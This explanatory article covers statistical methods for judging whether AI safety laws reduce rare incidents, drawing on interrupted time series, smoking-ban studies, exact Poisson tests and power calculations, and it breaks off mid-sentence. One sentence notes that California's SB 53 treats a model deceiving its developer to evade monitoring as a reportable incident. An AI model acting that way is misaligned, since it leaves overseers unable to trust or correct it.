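# Measuring Whether AI Safety Laws Prevent Incidents When Few Incidents Have Been Observed

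## What would it mean for a law to have prevented AI incidents?

An AI safety law places legal duties on the people who build, sell or operate AI systems, with the aim of reducing the harm those systems cause. For example, a law might require a company testing self-driving cars to report collisions, or the developer of a very large language model to publish a safety plan. Once such a law has been in force for a while, legislators, companies and the public want to know whether it worked. Comparing the number of harmful events before and after the law can easily mislead, as researchers in road safety and medicine have learned from decades of making such comparisons. AI adds another difficulty because, for many of the harms that the new laws address, few or no events have been recorded.

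A law prevents an incident if the incident would have happened without the law but does not happen with it. After a law takes effect, evaluators have a record of the incidents that happened under it, but they have to estimate the counterfactual, which is the number that would have happened over the same period without it. The law's effect is the difference between the counterfactual and the number that did happen. Suppose a country has 4 incidents in the year after a law takes effect. If it would have had 6 without the law, the law prevented 2. If it would have had 4 anyway, the law prevented none, even if there were 10 the year before.

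### Why a fall is not yet an effect

A speeding campaign in Connecticut shows the problem with using the previous year's figure as the counterfactual. In 1955, 324 people died on the state's roads, a record for the decade. That December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first offence. In 1956, 284 people died. Ribicoff credited the programme with saving forty lives, a reduction of 12.3%, which assumes that 324 people would have died again in 1956 without it.

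In their classic 1968 paper *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross set out six other explanations for a fall like this one. A separate event in 1956, such as dry weather or safer new cars, might have caused it. Gradual improvements in roads and medical care might also have caused it. Publicity about the 1955 toll might have made drivers more careful without any new penalty. A change in record-keeping can also change a count. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over recording them from the local police. The fall might also be ordinary instability. Campbell and Ross wrote that the same 12.3% drop in a single township would have left them "totally unimpressed", because small numbers vary a lot from year to year for no particular reason.

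The explanation that troubled them most was regression toward the mean. A governor is most likely to crack down after an exceptionally bad year, which is usually due partly to bad luck. That bad luck does not carry over, so the next year tends to be better with or without a crackdown. AI laws probably face the same problem, since a run of alarming incidents is one of the things that prompts legislators to act.

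Campbell and Ross then looked at nine years of deaths in Connecticut and four neighbouring states. They found a sustained fall after 1955 but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it. They had data on hundreds of deaths a year, far more than most evaluators of an AI law can expect.

Accounting for an existing trend can even change whether a law appears to have helped or harmed. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe a hypothetical case in which an organisation's results were already improving before it introduced a machine-learning system. The average result was better after the launch than before, but worse than if the earlier trend had continued, so the system did harm. The same can happen with a law. If a country has 10, 8 and 6 incidents in the three years before a law and 5 in the year after, the law appears to have prevented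 3 incidents compared with the earlier average of 8. But if the downward trend had continued, there would have been 4 incidents, so there was one more than expected. Both 8 and 4 are assumptions about how many incidents would have happened that year without the law, and disagreements over a law's effect are mostly about which assumption to use.

### Incidents, exposure and rates

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, except where a law or database uses its own definition. These definitions differ. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a monitor of AI incidents, defines an incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls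 an event that is only potentially harmful a hazard. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, such as an AI agent starting to delete a hospital's files before a technician stops it. They found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025.

California's law on the largest AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic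 risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

These differences change the count. Wei and Heim mention a financial scam, carried out with the help of general-purpose AI, that cost its victim $25.6 million. The scam is an incident under the OECD's definition, but the loss is only about a fortieth of California's damage threshold. An evaluator has to pick one definition and use it for both the pre-period, which is the record before the law takes effect, and the post-period, which is the record after.

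Evaluators also need to divide the number of incidents by exposure, the amount of AI activity that could produce an incident, such as the miles that self-driving cars cover or the hours that AI agents work. The result is the incident rate. Where exposure is constant or unknown, evaluators divide by time instead, which gives incidents per year. Suppose that coding agents cause 6 incidents in 2 million hours of work before a law and 6 in 4 million hours after it. The count is the same, but the rate has halved, from 3 per million hours to 1.5.

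Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of this sort among self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents recorded from press reports was roughly flat while the companies drove more, so incidents per million miles drifted down. The counts alone would not have shown this decline, although it was weak enough that chance could easily have produced it.

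The rate ratio measures a law's effect as the incident rate with the law divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the law made no difference, 0.5 means it halved the rate, and 2 means it doubled the rate. For the coding agents, the rate after the law divided by the rate before it is 0.5. This equals the rate ratio only if the rate would have stayed at 3 per million hours without the law. If the agents were becoming more reliable anyway, and their incident rate would have fallen to 1.5 without the law, the rate ratio is 1.

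### Where the counts come from

Media-based databases gather incidents from press coverage and public submissions. The best known is the crowdsourced AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD's monitor crawls the web for news reports. Mandatory reports come from companies legally required to file them, such as developers covered by SB 53 or firms that test self-driving cars in California, which must report each collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Company disclosures are information that developers share voluntarily, with the public or with one another. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have agreed to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of the agreement's use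 as unclear.

Two records of incidents involving the same technology can differ widely. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while California's mandatory reports reached as many as 22. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 between the two series, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The records differ partly because the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, also includes incidents outside California and cars with a human supervisor. The press also passes over minor collisions and covers dramatic ones repeatedly. An evaluator could well reach different conclusions about a self-driving rule depending on which record they used.

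Public access varies too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public file SB 53 reports. Outsiders cannot obtain the contents of these reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and legislators who receive the reports may see redacted versions.

### Why AI is a hard case

Serious AI incidents are scarce. Self-driving cars are among the best-documented AI systems in public use, yet Abraham and colleagues had only 75 incidents to study from the 128 months to February 2025, and 57% of those months had none. There is much less data for evaluating a law aimed at catastrophes.

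The technology also changes faster than a record can build up. Incidents involving deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video made with AI) stayed near zero in the same database through 2022, then surged in 2023. An evaluator who had projected the earlier years forward would have set the counterfactual far too low, and a law that took effect at the end of 2022 would have seemed to cause the surge. Self-driving fleets grew roughly a hundredfold over the decade that Abraham and colleagues studied. So a ten-year record may mostly cover different systems, used by fewer people for other purposes.

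The laws are also new. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, and the EU's requirement was not yet in effect. California enacted SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026, so by the start of October 2026 it had been in force for nine months. The first official summary of the incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because developers had no duty to file such reports before the law, the record has no earlier period for comparison.

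### The chance of an empty year

With so few events, the first thing to establish about a quiet year is how often one would turn up by luck. The standard tool is the Poisson model, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a given rate. It needs a single number, m, the expected count: the average number of incidents that the period would produce if one could run it many times over. The probability of seeing exactly k incidents is then

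P(k) = exp(−m) × m^k / k!

where exp(−m) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −m, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). For zero incidents everything but the first term drops out:

P(0) = exp(−m)

The short formula comes from dividing the year into small slices. If a system causes two incidents a year on average and the year is split into 1,000 equal slices, each slice has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of containing an incident and a 998 in 1,000 chance of containing none. The year is free of incidents only if every slice is. If the slices are independent, the probability of that is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.135, which matches exp(−2) to three decimal places.

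A year with no incidents becomes less likely as the expected count rises. The probability is 37% when one incident is expected, 5% when three are, and just under 1% when five are. A catastrophe that happens on average once in twenty years has an expected count of 0.05 per year, so even if a law had no effect, the probability of no catastrophe in its first year would be exp(−0.05), or about 95%.

The self-driving record offers a rough check on the model. It contains 75 incidents in 128 months, an average of 0.59 a month. At that rate, the formula predicts that 56% of months will have no incidents, and 57% had none. The match is close, but it tests only the share of empty months. AI incidents will often not be independent, because one faulty software update can cause several in a week. When incidents cluster, empty periods are more common than the formula predicts for the same average.

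In a hypothetical country, 12 incidents of a certain kind occur in the ten years before a law and none in the first year after it. We assume for now that exposure, the definition of an incident, and the completeness of the record stayed the same over all eleven years. The rate falls from 1.2 incidents a year to zero, so the ratio of the post-law rate to the pre-law rate is zero. Taken literally, that ratio means the law eliminated these incidents.

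A minister who sponsored the law might well say that it prevented incidents. An opponent might answer that one quiet year proves nothing, and that the total of 12 doesn't show when the incidents happened. They could have come at about one a year throughout, or mostly clustered just before parliament acted. What can either of them conclude about the law from the same twelve incidents and one year without any?

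## How does an interrupted time series estimate the effect of a law?

The minister is comparing an average before the law with a count after it. If incidents were already becoming more or less frequent, the difference includes that trend as well as any effect of the law. Suppose the monthly count grows by 0.1 every month and the law does nothing. With three years of data before the law and two years after it, the midpoints of the two periods are 30 months apart. The later average will therefore be 30 × 0.1 = 3 incidents a month higher than the earlier one, and the law will appear to have increased incidents.

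An interrupted time series allows for such a trend. Evaluators fit a line to the data from before the law, extend it past the date of the law, and compare it with what happened afterwards. The extended line is their estimate of what would have happened without the law.

### One line before the law and another after it

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation for what statisticians call segmented regression:

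Y = b0 + b1 × T + b2 × X + b3 × T × X

Y is the outcome, such as incidents per month, and T is the number of months since the record began. X is 0 before the law takes effect and 1 afterwards. Before the law, the last two terms are zero, so the model is a straight line that starts at b0 and rises by b1 a month. After the law, the slope is b1 + b3, so b3 is the change in the monthly trend. The counterfactual for any month after the law extends the pre-law line and equals b0 + b1 × T.

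Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, show that the remaining coefficient in this equation, b2, is the gap between the two lines at month 0, long before the law. If the law takes effect in month d, the change in level on that date is b2 + b3 × d. It is easy to mistake b2 alone for this change, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe it as the change in level following the law.

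The difference can reverse the sign of the answer. Suppose incidents start at 10 a month and rise by 0.1 a month until month 40, when a law takes effect and they drop from 14 to 12 and stay there. The slope after the law is zero, so b3 is −0.1 and b2 is 12 − 10 = 2. The change on the date of the law is 2 − 0.1 × 40 = −2. An evaluator who took b2 for the immediate effect would report that the law added two incidents a month when it had removed two. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* surveyed 153 studies of drug use and found that 60 printed their equation and interpreted its coefficients, and 15 of those 60 misinterpreted b2. They could have avoided the problem by counting the months in the last term from the date of the law, as b3 × (T − d) × X. The problem also goes away if the evaluator expects only a change in level and leaves out the b3 term.

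Counts need a further adjustment, because a falling straight line eventually predicts fewer than zero incidents. For the country in the previous section that had 10, 8 and 6 incidents in successive years, the straight line gives 4 for the next year and −2 three years after that. Evaluators of counts therefore usually model the logarithm of the expected count. With a change in level only, the equation becomes

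log(expected count) = log(exposure) + b0 + b1 × T + b2 × X

On this scale a trend is a constant percentage change, so the predicted count can approach zero but never fall below it. For the same country, a Poisson model estimates that incidents fell about 22% a year and predicts 4.7 for the next year, compared with 4 from the straight line. Since 5 occurred, most of the law's apparent harm came from fitting a straight line.

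Statisticians call the term log(exposure) an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so if self-driving cars cover twice as many miles, the model predicts twice as many incidents. The trend and the law's effect therefore refer to incidents per mile. The rate ratio is e raised to the power b2, so if b2 is −0.69, the ratio is 0.5.

### The Italian smoking ban

On 10 January 2005, Italy banned smoking in indoor public places. Barone-Adesi, Gasparrini and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Italian Smoking Regulation on Rates of Hospital Admission*, studied the ban's effect on acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, in all 20 Italian regions. Lopez Bernal and colleagues use part of the same data as their worked example. According to *A continuous data driven translational model to evaluate effectiveness*, this subset covers only Sicilians aged up to 69, so the result is an estimate for Sicily.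 It spans 59 months, from January 2002 to November 2006, with roughly 600 to 1,100 admissions a month.

Admissions fell by 5.6%, from 10,378 in 2004 to 9,802 in 2005. But they had been rising before the ban, so without it there would probably have been more admissions in 2005 than in 2004. Lopez Bernal and colleagues fitted a Poisson model with a trend, a change in level, and the population as the offset. They estimated a rate ratio of 0.894 (95% confidence interval 0.864 to 0.925), a reduction of about 11%, which is nearly twice the fall from 2004 to 2005. If the model is right, 95% of intervals calculated this way in repeated studies would contain the true ratio.

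Comparing the average rates before and after the ban over the whole record would have given an even worse estimate. Wang and colleagues fitted straight lines to the same data and found that the admission rate, measured per 1,000 people per year, rose by about 0.01 a month before the ban and dropped by 0.25 when the ban began. The midpoints of the two periods are about 30 months apart, so the trend alone would have raised the later average by about 0.3. On these rounded figures, the rise cancels out the drop, and someone comparing the two averages would have concluded that the ban had no effect.

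Wang and colleagues also show why it matters to read b2 correctly. The drop on the date of the ban was 0.25, with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error due to chance) of 0.08. The gap between the lines at month 0 was 0.29, with a standard error of 0.22. The two estimates are close because the slope hardly changed, but the first is clear evidence of a fall, while the second could easily be due to chance.

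Lopez Bernal and colleagues then checked whether their result depended on details of the model. After they adjusted for seasonal variation in coronary admissions, the ratio was 0.885, with an interval from 0.839 to 0.933. Separately, they allowed for overdispersion, which means that the counts varied more than a Poisson model assumes. The ratio stayed at about 0.894, and the interval widened to between 0.839 and 0.953, still below 1. They describe the widening as marginal, though the interval nearly doubled in width.

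The estimate held up because each month had hundreds of admissions. In a month with 850 expected admissions, an 11% fall is more than 90 patients, while chance alone typically changes the count by about 30. By contrast, the AI Incident Database lists 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, about as many as the coronary patients Sicilian hospitals admitted every three days.

Studies of smoking bans elsewhere suggest that estimates can be more extreme when there is less data. *Longitudinal Impact of the Smoking Ban Legislation in Acute Coronary Syndrome Admissions* mentions two very small studies that found falls of between 27% and 40%, using only six months of data after a ban. A pooled analysis of more than 30 studies found a fall of 10%, close to the Sicilian figure. The places in the small studies may have benefited more than most from their bans, but small samples are also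 more likely to produce extreme estimates by chance.

### What evaluators have to assume

The gap between the two lines measures the law's effect only if the old trend would have continued without the law. Evaluators can't check this assumption directly, because the law did take effect. It is easier to accept for coronary disease in Sicily, where the population's age and habits change slowly, than for deepfakes, which surged in 2023.

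Researchers also have to assume that nothing else changed the outcome at about the same time. The design handles gradual changes fairly well because they are already part of the trend, but the effect of a sudden change is much harder to separate from the law's. Lopez Bernal and colleagues mention that Italian hospitals had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed how many coronary events doctors detected. If most hospitals had adopted it in January 2005, researchers could not have separated its effect from that of the smoking ban. For an AI law, the equivalent might be companies releasing a new generation of models in the month the law takes effect.

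The method also assumes that the law did not change behaviour before it took effect. Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, give the example of a cigarette tax. Smokers who know the tax is coming stock up, so sales rise beforehand and the trend projected past the tax date is too high. AI companies could instead comply early. Developers had about three months to change their practices between SB 53's enactment and the date it took effect. If they prevented incidents in those months, the projected trend would be too low and the estimate of the law's effect would be too small.

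The method of measurement also has to stay the same. This is a particular problem in studying laws because, as Campbell and Ross observed, governments often change how they keep records when they reform something else. For example, recorded crime in Chicago rose dramatically when Orlando Wilson reorganised the police.

Finally, evaluators need to decide what kind of effect to look for before they see the results. A law might reduce incidents at once, gradually change the trend, start working after a delay, or work only for a while. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against choosing whichever pattern fits the outcome data best, because if evaluators try enough patterns, one will often fit random variation. Barone-Adesi and colleagues had reason to expect an immediate drop after the smoking ban, because earlier research suggested that the acute effects of passive smoking on the heart disappear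 soon after exposure stops. It is harder to say in advance how quickly a duty to publish a safety plan should reduce incidents.

### Seasons and neighbouring months

A seasonal pattern can bias an estimate when the periods before and after a law contain a different mix of months. If a disease is most common in winter and the period after the law runs from March to August, the law will seem to work. Evaluators can compare each month with the same month in other years, or add pairs of sine and cosine waves to the model so that the expected count rises and falls over the year. Either method needs at least a few full years of data to estimate the pattern.

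Autocorrelation is the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. One cause is seasonality. Another might be a fault in a widely used AI model that causes incidents for several months until its developer fixes it. Standard tests treat every month as independent evidence, so when neighbouring months resemble each other, the tests make an estimate look more certain than it is. If the correlation between one month and the next is r, then n months carry about as much information about the average as n × (1 − r) / (1 + r) independent months. With r = 0.5, two years of monthly data carry about as much information as eight independent months.

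Campbell and Ross noted in 1968 that autocorrelation leads the usual tests to find too many significant differences, meaning differences larger than chance would usually produce. Standard corrections now exist, but many researchers do not use them. Baicker and Svoronos cite a review of 220 studies of drug use, which found that researchers tried to account for autocorrelation in only 66% of them and for seasonality in only 31%. In the Sicilian data, Lopez Bernal and colleagues found very little autocorrelation, and even less after adjusting for the seasons.

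### Laws that follow a bad year

Regression toward the mean, which may explain the fall in Connecticut's road deaths in 1956, can be very large when counts are small. Suppose a country has three incidents a year on average, with no trend, and its parliament passes a law after any year with six or more. Under the Poisson model, that happens about one year in twelve, and those years have 6.6 incidents on average. Even if the law has no effect, the following year will have three on average, so the law will seem to have cut incidents by 55%.

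Campbell and Ross used their nine years of data to check whether 1956 looked like a recovery of this kind. The fall that year was less than half the previous year's rise. It was the largest in the series, but only slightly larger than the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958. Rhode Island, which had no crackdown, had a steeper fall than Connecticut that year. These comparisons fit the idea that 1955 was partly bad luck.

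A single unlucky year can't easily explain the later figures. Deaths in Connecticut kept falling through 1959 while Rhode Island's rate climbed again, so the gap between the two states kept widening. The statistician Gene Glass tested the monthly figures with a method that allows for autocorrelation, and found that chance would produce a fall that large slightly more than one time in ten. Campbell and Ross add that even a clearly significant result would not have settled the question, because regression toward the mean can also produce one.

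A longer pre-period helps if evaluators average over it, since one bad year then counts for less. Fitting a trend to it can make the estimate worse. Suppose a country has 3, 3, 3, 3 and then 8 incidents in the five years before a law, and the true rate is 3 a year throughout. The five-year average is 4, which is slightly too high. But the last year makes the best-fitting straight line rise by one incident a year, so the line predicts 7 incidents for the year after the law. If 3 then occur, an evaluator using the average would conclude that the law prevented one incident, while one using the trend would conclude that it prevented four.

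### Comparisons with randomised trials

Researchers can test the design against a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. They set aside the trial's control group and estimate the effect by comparing the treated group with its own past. If the design works, this estimate should roughly match the trial's result.

Baicker and Svoronos did this with a 2008 lottery in Oregon. The state drew 30,000 names from a waiting list of 90,000 people and let the winners apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers had records of emergency visits for 24,646 people on the list in the Portland area, of whom 9,626 had won. Over the following year and a half, the winners made on average 0.101 more visits than the losers, or about 10% more.

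The interrupted time series used 31 two-week periods before the lottery and 41 after it, and gave an estimate of 0.280 fewer visits per person. This estimate was statistically significant but had the wrong sign. Controlling for flu cases did not help, nor did aligning the data by the date each winner was notified. Modelling the weeks of the lottery's sign-up period separately shrank the estimate to 0.069 fewer visits, which was indistinguishable from zero but still had the wrong sign. A simple before-and-after comparison gave 0.037 more visits, which was in the right direction but too small.

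The likely reason is the same as in the example with 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8 incidents. Emergency visits in the group rose before the lottery and were especially high in the last few periods. People probably signed up because they had recently needed care, and hospitals may have encouraged patients to apply. Extending the straight line projected a continued rise, when the rise would have faded anyway. Economists call this kind of temporary change Ashenfelter's dip, after a study of job training in which participants' earnings fell just before they enrolled.

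Baicker and Svoronos conclude that whether to use the design matters more than the details of the model, since three of their four versions agreed with one another and were all significantly wrong. They suggest searching the data for the date of the biggest break without specifying when the policy began. In Oregon, the biggest break was at the start of the sign-up period, a warning that the trend was unreliable. They also looked at annual figures for the whole state, whose residents had not signed up for anything. With 2008 as the policy date, a model showed highly significant changes in emergency use when they used data up to 2010, but no significant change once they added the next three years.

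The design has performed better in other comparisons. Baicker and Svoronos describe work by Fretheim and colleagues, who reanalysed trials of nine changes in healthcare, such as computerised alerts for doctors. The interrupted time series largely agreed with the trial in all but one case, and adding a comparison group resolved that disagreement. Fretheim and colleagues counted two results as agreeing if their confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient standard because wide intervals overlap easily. *Assessing the Validity of Comparative Interrupted Time Series Designs and Practice* also cites comparisons in which the design came close to a trial's results when researchers included a comparison group. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in their textbook *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, call the design "one of the most effective and powerful"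 available without randomisation, especially with additions such as a comparison group.

The two sets of results are compatible. A change inside a clinic is made in a fairly controlled setting, where evaluators can usually find out what else changed at the time. AI laws are probably more like the Oregon lottery. They apply across a whole state or country, and if legislators act because incidents have recently increased, the data from before the law will end with the kind of rise that caused the model's error in Oregon.

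### Outcomes that drop out of the results

Even a sound design can mislead if researchers choose which results to publish after seeing them. Nguyen, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias*, looked for this in 44 health studies that used interrupted time series and had plans published in advance. They compared the outcomes in each plan with those in the final report.

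Of the 388 outcomes that could be checked, 52% differed between the plan and the report. Most often the report left out a planned outcome, but researchers also added outcomes or promoted a minor outcome to a main one. Of the studies that could be checked, 74% had at least one discrepancy, and the researchers explained only 28% of the changes. Studies with published plans are a small and probably careful minority, so these changes may be more common in other studies.

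Nguyen and colleagues found no clear evidence that researchers were hiding unwelcome results. Among the results that appeared, the odds of full reporting were 1.06 times as high for favourable results as for others (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.53). This interval is compatible with no bias or with a moderate bias in either direction, and the estimate does not account for outcomes that researchers left out altogether.

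An evaluator of an AI law would have plenty of room for such choices because "incident" has so many definitions. An evaluator who had planned to count "AI incidents" could report deepfakes, self-driving collisions or financial losses, depending on which had fallen. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a plan that says exactly how researchers will measure each outcome and over what intervals they will count it. But a plan can't guarantee that enough events will occur to analyse. When researchers in the 44 studies did explain why they had dropped an outcome, they most often said that the events were too rare to analyse, a reason they gave for 22 outcomes.

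## How much can a handful of incidents show?

Even when incidents are too rare for a regression, evaluators can compare two small counts with an exact test. The hypothetical country from the first section had 12 incidents in the ten years before its law and none in the year after. To judge the minister's claim that the law worked, an evaluator can calculate how likely a year without incidents would be if the law had no effect.

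### An exact test for two counts

Suppose that incidents occurred at a rate of λ a year before the law and r × λ a year after it, where r is the rate ratio. The record covers T0 years before the law and T1 years after it. Under the Poisson model, the expected counts are λT0 and rλT1. If the two periods are independent, the probability of N0 incidents before and N1 after is the product of two Poisson probabilities:

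[exp(−λT0) × (λT0)^N0 / N0!] × [exp(−rλT1) × (rλT1)^N1 / N1!]

The evaluator doesn't know λ, but can get rid of it by taking the total, N = N0 + N1, as given and asking only how the incidents split between the two periods. The total also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λT0 + rλT1. Dividing the product above by the probability of that total leaves

P(N1 after the law, given N in total) = N! / (N0! × N1!) × p^N1 × (1 − p)^N0

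p = rT1 / (T0 + rT1)

This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of N1 heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Each incident is a toss, and it counts as heads if it happened after the law. If the law had no effect, r is 1 and p is the share of the total time that came after the law.

Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, trace tests of this kind to Przyborowski and Wilenski in 1940. Engineers at Microsoft use the same test to check whether a software update has made the company's cloud machines fail more often. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* that no other test of two Poisson rates misses fewer real differences for the same rate of false alarms.

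If the law had no effect, p is 1/11 for the hypothetical country, and the probability that all 12 incidents would fall in the first ten years is (10/11)^12, or about 32%. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant only if that probability is 5% or less.

The evaluator can use the same formula to find which rate ratios, r, fit the data. The chance of a year without incidents falls to 5% when (10 / (10 + r))^12 = 0.05, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of r ≈ 2.8. The record is therefore compatible with a law that did anything from eliminating incidents to nearly tripling their rate.

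The choice of comparison period can change the result. If 8 of the 12 incidents happened in the last two years before the law, an evaluator might compare the incident-free year after it with those two years alone, perhaps because older incidents involved obsolete systems. If the law had no effect and incidents were equally likely in each of the three years, the probability that all 8 would fall in the first two is (2/3)^8, or about 4%. The law appears to have worked, but regression toward the mean could also explain the result. The evaluator should choose the comparison period before seeing the outcome.

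When incidents are few, even a fall to zero may not be significant at the 5% level. If the law did nothing and the periods before and after it are equally long, the probability of four incidents before and none after is 6.25%, and the probability of five and none is 3.1%, so a significant result requires at least five incidents. With ten years before the law and one after, it requires at least 32. A country with 12 incidents in those ten years could not have had a significant result after one year, even with no incidents in that year.

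For the same reason, the test produces false alarms less often than the stated 5%, and the intervals based on it contain the true value more often than stated. Cousins and colleagues found that the mid-P correction, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, brings the average coverage close to the stated level. For the hypothetical country, it lowers the 32% to 16% and the upper limit from 2.8 to 2.1. An evaluator using it still couldn't rule out that the law had doubled the rate.

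### The rule of three

When the expected number of incidents is m, the probability of observing none is exp(−m), which falls to 5% when m is 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. So a period without incidents is evidence at the 5% level only if the evaluator would have expected at least about three incidents without the law.

If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper 95% limit on the risk is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The examples in Hanley and Lippman-Hand's paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995)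 recommended the rule to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting zero deaths from new kinds of keyhole surgery. They give it for series of more than 30 patients, where the approximation is good.

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a policy change at a hospital short of monitored beds, which starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%, which few hospitals would accept for patients they had classed as low-risk.

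The rule gives the minimum time to wait before an incident-free record counts as evidence that a law works. At 1.2 incidents a year, the wait is two and a half years, long enough to expect three incidents if the law had no effect. The exact test requires slightly longer, about two years and ten months, because the earlier rate is only an estimate. If a catastrophe happens on average once in twenty years, the wait is sixty years, and a single catastrophe in that time would end the incident-free record.

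### How many incidents it takes to detect a halving

Once both periods contain incidents, a simple approximation describes how precise the estimate is. The variance of the logarithm of the rate ratio is

variance = 1/N0 + 1/N1

The standard error is the square root of this. The formula works because chance typically changes a Poisson count of N by about √N, which is a proportional error of 1/√N in each period. It is undefined when either count is zero.

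The standard error depends only on the number of incidents, however many people or machines produced them. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta-analysis* (Rose, Geist and Bruschettini, 2025) illustrates this with a trial of caffeine for premature infants. The 95 infants had more than 22,000 brief drops in blood oxygen, so the formula gives a standard error of only 0.014. An AI law, by contrast, may cover millions of users who have only a handful of recorded incidents between them, which would make the standard error large.

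Most of the variance comes from the smaller count. With 1,000 incidents before a law and 4 after it, the standard error is about 0.5, almost the same as it would be with infinitely many incidents before the law.

The formula also gives a study's power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true change in the logarithm has to be 2.8 standard errors. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, so a study of a law that halves incidents needs a standard error of about 0.25. If the two periods are equally long, that takes about 49 incidents before the law and 25 after it. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) derives a general formula that gives the same answer in this case. In the paper's simulations of Poisson counts, the formula slightly overstated the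 numbers needed for large effects.

| True rate ratio | Incidents needed before the law | Incidents needed after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 105 |
| 0.8 | 355 | 284 |
| 0.9 | 1,490 | 1,340 |

The AI Incident Database's 75 self-driving incidents would barely be enough to detect a halving of the incident rate. Few safety rules have an effect that large. Detecting a reduction of about 11%, like that from the Sicilian smoking ban, would take more than a thousand incidents both before and after the rule.

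Low power also makes statistically significant results likely to exaggerate a law's effect. Suppose a law halves the expected number of incidents from 12 to 6 over equal periods. The power is only about 28%, so most studies would miss the effect. If 12 incidents occurred before the law, an evaluator would need to see 3 or fewer afterwards for a significant result. The law would then appear to have cut incidents by at least 75%, although its true effect was 50%.

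*Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2019) used simulated count data to estimate the power of interrupted time series, meaning how often the model detects an effect built into the data. It generated 200 datasets for each combination of settings. With 48 time points, such as two years of monthly data on each side of a law, and no correlation between neighbouring months, the model detected a 63% fall in 75% of datasets and a 39% fall in 39% of datasets. Detecting the smaller fall with 80% power required 80 time points. Because each detection rate comes from only 200 datasets, it could be off by several percentage points.

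Liu and colleagues varied the number of time points rather than the number of incidents, so their results can't be compared directly with the figures of 49 and 25 incidents. But their model also had to estimate a trend, which takes more data because a drop halfway through a record looks a lot like a gradual decline. If the law halves an otherwise flat rate, also estimating a straight trend multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by about 3.7. The evaluator then needs roughly 180 incidents before the law and 90 after it.

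In the same simulations, increases were easier to detect than decreases. With 32 time points, the model detected a rise to 2.7 times the earlier level in 80% of datasets, but a fall by the same factor in only 38%. A law that works leaves fewer incidents to analyse, so evaluators will tend to notice a harmful law sooner than a helpful one.

### Starting from a prior belief

A significance test measures how surprising a year without incidents would be if the law did nothing. The minister probably wants to know how likely it is that the law worked. To answer that, an evaluator needs a prior, which is a probability for each possible effect of the law before seeing the data. The evaluator then updates the prior with Bayes' rule. The odds of one effect against another after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as likely the data are under the first effect as under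 the second.

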